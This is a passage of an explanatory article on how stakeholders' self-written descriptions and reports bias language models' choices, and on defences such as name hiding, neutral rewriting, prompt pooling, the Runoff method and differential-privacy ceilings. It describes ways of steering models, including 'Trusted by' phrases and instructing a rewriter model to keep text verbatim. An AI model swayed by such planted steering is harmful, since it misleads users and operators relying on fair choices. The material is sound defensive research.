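Other changes to the template can replace one bias with another. When Brucks and Toubia labelled the options with letters, GPT-4 preferred B to C 74% of the time. Using symbols instead reduced the preference between labels to 54%, but GPT-4 then picked the first option 73% of the time, up from 54%. Asking for an explanation lowered GPT-4's preference for the first option and raised GPT-3's.

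These tests concern order and labels, and Khan and colleagues found that models told to disregard a story's source also largely kept their preferences. An instruction to ignore praise might work better, since a model can recognise praise. A designer can check by repeating the audit's praise test with the instruction added. The damp test needs repeating as well, in case the instruction makes the model discount facts.

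### Hide names and rewrite the reports

A name the model never reads can't affect its choice. Faghih and colleagues added phrases such as "Trusted by" or "Recommended by" to a tool's description, followed by the name of a well-known company or person. GPT-4.1 then used the tool 9% to 44% more often than an identical one without the phrase, while the phrases barely changed how often Qwen2.5-7B used it. A platform can delete such phrases and replace the tools' own names with neutral labels. But hiding names also removes some good evidence, such as a medical journal's name on a medical paper.

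The operator can also have a second model rewrite every report in one neutral format. If this works perfectly, two equally good tools end up with the same description, and the choice between them depends on their position. Faghih and colleagues tested two identical tools with identical descriptions. GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly. An operator who rewrites reports this way therefore needs a separate remedy for the effect of order.

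The rewriting model also reads the original text, so a stakeholder can try to steer it instead. She could ask it to keep a sentence word for word. She could also make a plain claim, such as that her tool is actively maintained. A faithful rewriter would keep this claim in neutral wording, and the claim had a large effect on GPT-4.1. Even without such steering, the rewriter can bias the choice, for example by writing more about some tools than others, since GPT-4.1 slightly favoured longer descriptions.

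An auditor can limit this risk by giving the rewriter less freedom. Suppose the rewriter handles each report separately and can only tick boxes on a short form, and adding praise to a report changes the ticks in 4% of runs. If the picking model sees only the forms, the praise can shift its probability of picking any option by at most 0.04, because the forms are unchanged in the other 96% of runs. The same argument gives no useful limit if the rewriter writes free paragraphs, because its wording varies from run to run and almost every run would count as changed.

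### Average over prompts

Brucks and Toubia had more success with pooling. In their main experiment, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 chose which of two sets of items, such as groups of five countries, was closer to a third set. Each of 180 triplets appeared in 32 versions, covering every combination of two kinds of label, two label orders, two set orders, "closer" or "farther", and an explanation or none. On single prompts, GPT-4 picked the first option 63% of the time.

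The researchers then took the majority answer across the 32 versions of each triplet. The labels "Set 2" and "Set 3" had been assigned at random, so neither set should win more often overall. Set 2 won 50.01% of the time with GPT-4 and 50.06% with Llama 3.1, but on the most biased single prompts it won every time. Columbia Business School's press release, *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), presents these figures as a fall in the rate of picking the first option, though they measure how often the set randomly labelled "Set 2" won.

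A balanced design puts each set first as often as second, so a result near 50% is likely whatever the model does. Brucks and Toubia point out that a coin flip would also be unbiased, so they compared GPT-4's answers about single words with a rough, independent measure of how similar the words are. They found that pooling also made the answers more accurate. Pooling across the full design takes 32 calls per decision, but they recommend balancing at least the order and the labels, which takes four calls.

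Pooling can only cancel effects that vary between prompts. The member's reason for the library appears in all of them, so if it adds 0.9 to the library's log-odds in each one, it also adds 0.9 to their average.

Taking a majority can magnify her influence. Suppose the choice is between the library and the workshop, and her text raises the library's chance from 0.45 to 0.55 on each of 31 independent prompts. If the system averages the probabilities and draws once, the library's chance rises by 10 percentage points. If it takes the majority of the 31 picks, the chance rises from about 0.29 to about 0.71, more than 40 points. A designer who pools prompts should therefore average the probabilities and draw once.

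### Make the answer independent of the order

With three permitted uses, the system can prompt the model with the list in all six possible orders and average the results. The list's original order then makes no difference, because the system sends the same six prompts regardless. Twenty options have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so a system with a long list needs a shortcut.

The usual method is *cyclic averaging*. It moves the first option to the end of the list, asks again, and repeats this until every option has been in every position once. But the options keep the same neighbours, so a different starting order produces different prompts and can change the answer. On two open models and five sets of questions, Huang and colleagues found that shuffling the options changed 9.3% of answers with cyclic averaging and 18.6% with a single list.

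Their own method, *Runoff*, removes the dependence completely, provided the model responds identically to identical requests:

1. The system asks the model a yes-or-no question about each option alone, then rescales the odds of "yes" so that they sum to 1 across the options.
2. It keeps the highest-scoring options until they hold at least 99% of the probability, with a minimum of three. Options with equal scores stay or go together.
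3. It ranks these candidates by score and lists them for the model in that order, then in every rotation of it, so each candidate takes each position once.
4. It averages the log-probabilities from these lists and shares the candidates' combined probability between them accordingly. The other options keep their scores from the first step.

Each request in the first step contains only one option, so the scores can't depend on the order of the list. The scores determine the candidates and their ranking, and the ranking determines the lists in the third step. The model therefore receives the same requests whatever the order of the original list, even if it strongly favours the first position.

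The table gives averages over the five sets of questions. Each cell shows the share of answers that changed after a shuffle, then the share of correct answers.

| Model | Single list | Cyclic averaging | Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8%, 63.5% | 11.6%, 66.8% | 0%, 65.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14.4%, 73.0% | 7.1%, 73.8% | 0%, 72.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.2%, 75.4% | 6.6%, 77.2% | 0%, 77.0% |
| Jev 1.13 | 5.3%, 80.6% | 2.2%, 81.5% | 0.9%, 81.5% |

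Jev's remaining changes come from the service, which can return different probabilities for the same yes-or-no question. Runoff does worst on MMLU-Pro's exam-style questions. It was less accurate there than cyclic averaging, by 1.5 points with Qwen3-8B and 3.1 points with Gemma. When finding the correct answer takes reasoning, a model that judges each answer alone more often leaves the correct one out of the candidates.

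Runoff also helped an agent that operates a computer and chooses each action from a list. With runoff, the agent solved 27 of 316 tasks instead of 21 using one model, and 14 instead of 9 using another.

With 20 options and four candidates, Runoff has the model read 20 + 4² = 36 option entries, against 20² = 400 for cyclic averaging. On one set of 20-way questions, Runoff cut the time per decision from 308 to 77 milliseconds. But each of those questions had one right answer, and the saving depends on a few options scoring clearly above the rest. If the model scored all 20 permitted options equally, all 20 would be candidates and it would read 420 entries. The cooperative has only three uses to choose from, and Runoff keeps at least three candidates, so it offers little advantage over averaging across all six orders.

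None of this limits what a stakeholder gains by writing a better description. Huang and colleagues state that Runoff addresses only order, not other biases such as a preference for certain names. Praise that makes the model more likely to answer "yes" raises an option's score in the first step and can help it again in every later list. A system can therefore pass every shuffle test and still give the library its extra 22 points.

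### Put a ceiling on one report

A designer can instead require that no change to a single report moves any option's log-probability by more than a fixed amount, ε. Since each log-probability can rise or fall by at most ε, the largest change minus the smallest is at most 2ε. That difference is D, and the ceiling tanh(D/4) on the probability shift becomes

probability shift ≤ tanh(ε/2).

For ε = 0.1, the limit is about 0.05. The member's rewritten reason went far beyond this by raising the library's probability from 0.35 to 0.57, a change of 0.49 in log-probability.

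Computer scientists call this requirement *differential privacy*. They developed it to stop an analysis from revealing any one person's data, since a result that hardly changes when that person's data changes reveals little about them. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026), a paper on private images, derives the same tanh formula from how often an observer must err when guessing which of two datasets produced a result. Many procedures meet a slightly weaker standard, which allows a small extra probability δ. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) gives a limit for that case which works out as δ + (1 − δ) tanh(ε/2). With δ = 0.00001, the difference from tanh(ε/2) is negligible.

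McSherry and Talwar's *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) connected the idea to strategic behaviour. If no participant can affect the result much, none has much to gain by lying, whatever her preferences. The survey *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) defines differential privacy so that changing one report can multiply anyone's expected utility by at most e^ε. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and ε is small, no player can gain more than ε by misreporting, which lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 700 Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014) call approximate truthfulness. The ceiling on the probability shift gives a tighter limit on the gain, about half of ε.

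This result suits free text unusually well because the ceiling applies to any two texts, so the designer never has to define what counts as an honest text.

If one report can do little to change the result, a member gains almost nothing by polishing her reason or by taking the trouble to write an accurate one. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz observe in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* that every strategy, including lying, is then nearly as good as every other. They propose running, with a small probability, a different procedure designed only to reward honest answers.

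The ceiling also limits factual reports as much as praise. In the invented audit, the model chose the workshop 37% of the time before one member mentioned the damp, and the cooperative required that share to fall by more than 5 points. With ε = 0.1, one report can lower the share to no less than 37% × e^−0.1, or about 33.5%, so a system with this ceiling would fail the test. The cooperative could verify the damp and then state it in the shared part of the prompt, where the ceiling doesn't apply, but whoever writes that part would then need watching instead.

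Coalitions weaken the protection, because the limits add up. If k members coordinate their texts, they can change each log-probability by up to kε.

| ε | One report | Three reports | Seven reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A seller who registers under 20 names counts as a coalition of 20, and with ε = 0.1 could shift the probability of a choice by as much as 0.76. The ceiling's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the platform checks who is submitting reports.

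### Build a system that respects the ceiling

An ordinary language model reading seven texts in one prompt offers no such guarantee. One way to weaken the texts is to blend two sets of scores. Flemings and colleagues calculate the model's scores once with the context and once without it, then use

λ × (score with context) + (1 − λ) × (score without context).

If a report adds 0.9 to the library's score, setting λ to 0.1 reduces that to 0.09. Flemings and colleagues prove that a small enough λ achieves differential privacy, but that λ has to keep the influence below ε for every possible context and output. Testing a few hundred texts can't establish this, so a λ chosen through such tests reduces the influence but doesn't guarantee a limit on it.

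Another approach is to prevent the reports from ever sharing a prompt. It comes from research on *private in-context learning*, in which a model learns a task from confidential examples in its prompt. Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, introduced a procedure with four steps:

1. Split the examples into groups that don't overlap.
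2. Put the same question to the model once for each group, showing it only that group's examples.
3. Count how many of the answers favour each option.
4. Add random noise to each count and choose the option with the highest result.

Each example is in only one group, so changing it can change at most one vote, and the noise makes one vote hard to notice. With ε = 3, this method lowered GPT-3 Babbage's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive by only 0.04%. However, Wu and colleagues could add less noise because they drew a small random sample from a pool of up to 8,000 examples for each question, so any one example was unlikely to be used. Seven members with one text each don't have a pool that large.

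The procedure can also be used when there are too many possible replies to list. In one version, the model writes a reply for each group, and a program converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists and adds noise. The model then writes new candidates without any examples, and the program returns the candidate closest to the noisy average. A stakeholder can't fill the list of candidates with near-copies of her favourite, because the model doesn't read her text when it writes the candidates.

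Counting votes ignores how strongly the model favoured each answer. *Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2026) keeps that information by calling the model once per example and recording the log-probability of every option. Any value below −γ is raised to −γ, which limits how much one example can count against an option. The method then adds up the values for each option and draws one option, with probabilities proportional to exp(total × ε/(2γ)). Multiplying several models' probabilities like this is known as a *product of experts*.

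The paper's printed definition of this step sets values below −γ to zero, which would give the least likely options the highest score. However, the paper also gives the clipped probabilities a minimum of e^−γ, which implies that values below −γ should be raised to −γ instead.

With ε = 4 and eight examples, the method cost little. Accuracy was 86.3% at sorting news stories, compared with 87.5% when the model read all the examples together without protection, and 87.3% against 89.9% on a task with 14 categories. Noisy voting scored 65.5% and 46.3% on the same two tasks. But ε = 4 allows a shift of up to 0.96 under the general formula, which is hardly a limit at all. (For this method's one-token answers, D is at most ε, so the actual ceiling is tanh(1), or 0.76.)

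The drawback is clearer with a stricter ε. Romijnders and colleagues set ε = 1 and asked a model to match images to invented names, a task where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Examples | All read together, no protection | Read separately, no noise | Product of experts, ε = 1 | Noisy voting, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89.0% | 82.6% | 35.1% | 28.8% |
| 8 | 89.1% | 82.7% | 53.7% | 39.4% |
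| 20 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 69.8% |

Reading the examples separately lowered the score by about 6 points, however many there were. The randomness lowered it by another 47 points with four examples but only 5 with 20, because each extra example adds to the total while the noise stays the same.

The cooperative may lose more than 6 points if the model reads each text separately. If one member reports the damp and another reports the builder's offer to fix it, the model can't connect the two. Romijnders and colleagues prove that the error from separate reading vanishes as the number of examples grows, but only if the interactions between examples stay bounded.

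These methods work best when the answer is a single label, and are harder to use with models that reason before they answer. The guarantee covers every token the model samples, so the simplest way to keep the total at ε is to divide it equally among the tokens. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, each token gets 0.0001, and the reports would have almost no influence on what the model writes.

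### Small groups and single descriptions

The effect of group size is easy to calculate for a simple version of the voting method, in which the model reads each member's text separately and votes for a use. A program then draws a use with probability proportional to exp(cv), where v is the number of votes for that use. Rewriting one text can move one vote from one use to another, so D is 2c and the ceiling is tanh(c/2). The ceiling is 0.05 when c = 0.1 and 0.24 when c = 0.5.

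| Votes for the three uses | Leader's probability, ceiling 0.05 | Leader's probability, ceiling 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 7, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 40, 20, 10 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 400, 200, 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the stricter ceiling, a use that all seven texts support wins only half the time, while the same ceiling hardly affects a group of 700. The model's votes may also add little here. If the model votes for the library whenever a member's text argues for it, the cooperative could have asked each member to mark a favourite on the ballot instead of making seven model calls.

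Sellers and app developers pose a different problem because each usually supplies the only description of its own product. Capping the influence of that description would stop a developer from gaining much by calling its calendar tool the best, but it would also keep the model from using the fact that the tool works offline. A platform could instead cap the influence of each review, since thousands of users review the same few tools, and take each tool's features from a form that the platform checks.
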